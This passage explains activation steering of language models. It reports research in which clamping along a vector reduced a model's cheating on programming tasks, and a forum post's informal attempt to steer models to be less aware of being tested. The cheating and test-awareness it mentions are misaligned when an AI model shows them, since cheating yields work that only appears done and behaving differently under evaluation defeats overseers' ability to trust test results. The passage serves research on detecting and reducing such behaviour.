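Here v has length 1, p is how far the state lies along it, and τ is the limit. If τ is 2, the program lowers a p of 5 to 2 and leaves a p of 1 unchanged, so most of the reasoning is unaffected. Meek and colleagues report that this reduced cheating significantly without a comparable loss of ability, and that vectors from programming tasks also reduced cheating in other kinds of task. This was research on an open model, but it is a plausible practical use of steering, because the model can already write honest code and the vector only has to discourage one habit.

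Testers can also steer a model to make it less aware that it is being tested, in the hope that it will behave as it would with real users. The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* reports that computed vectors have a good reputation for this, but its author's own steering experiments went worse than expected. The range of steering strengths that worked was narrower in larger models. This was one person's informal test, so it is weak evidence of how well a developer with more time and better vectors could do.
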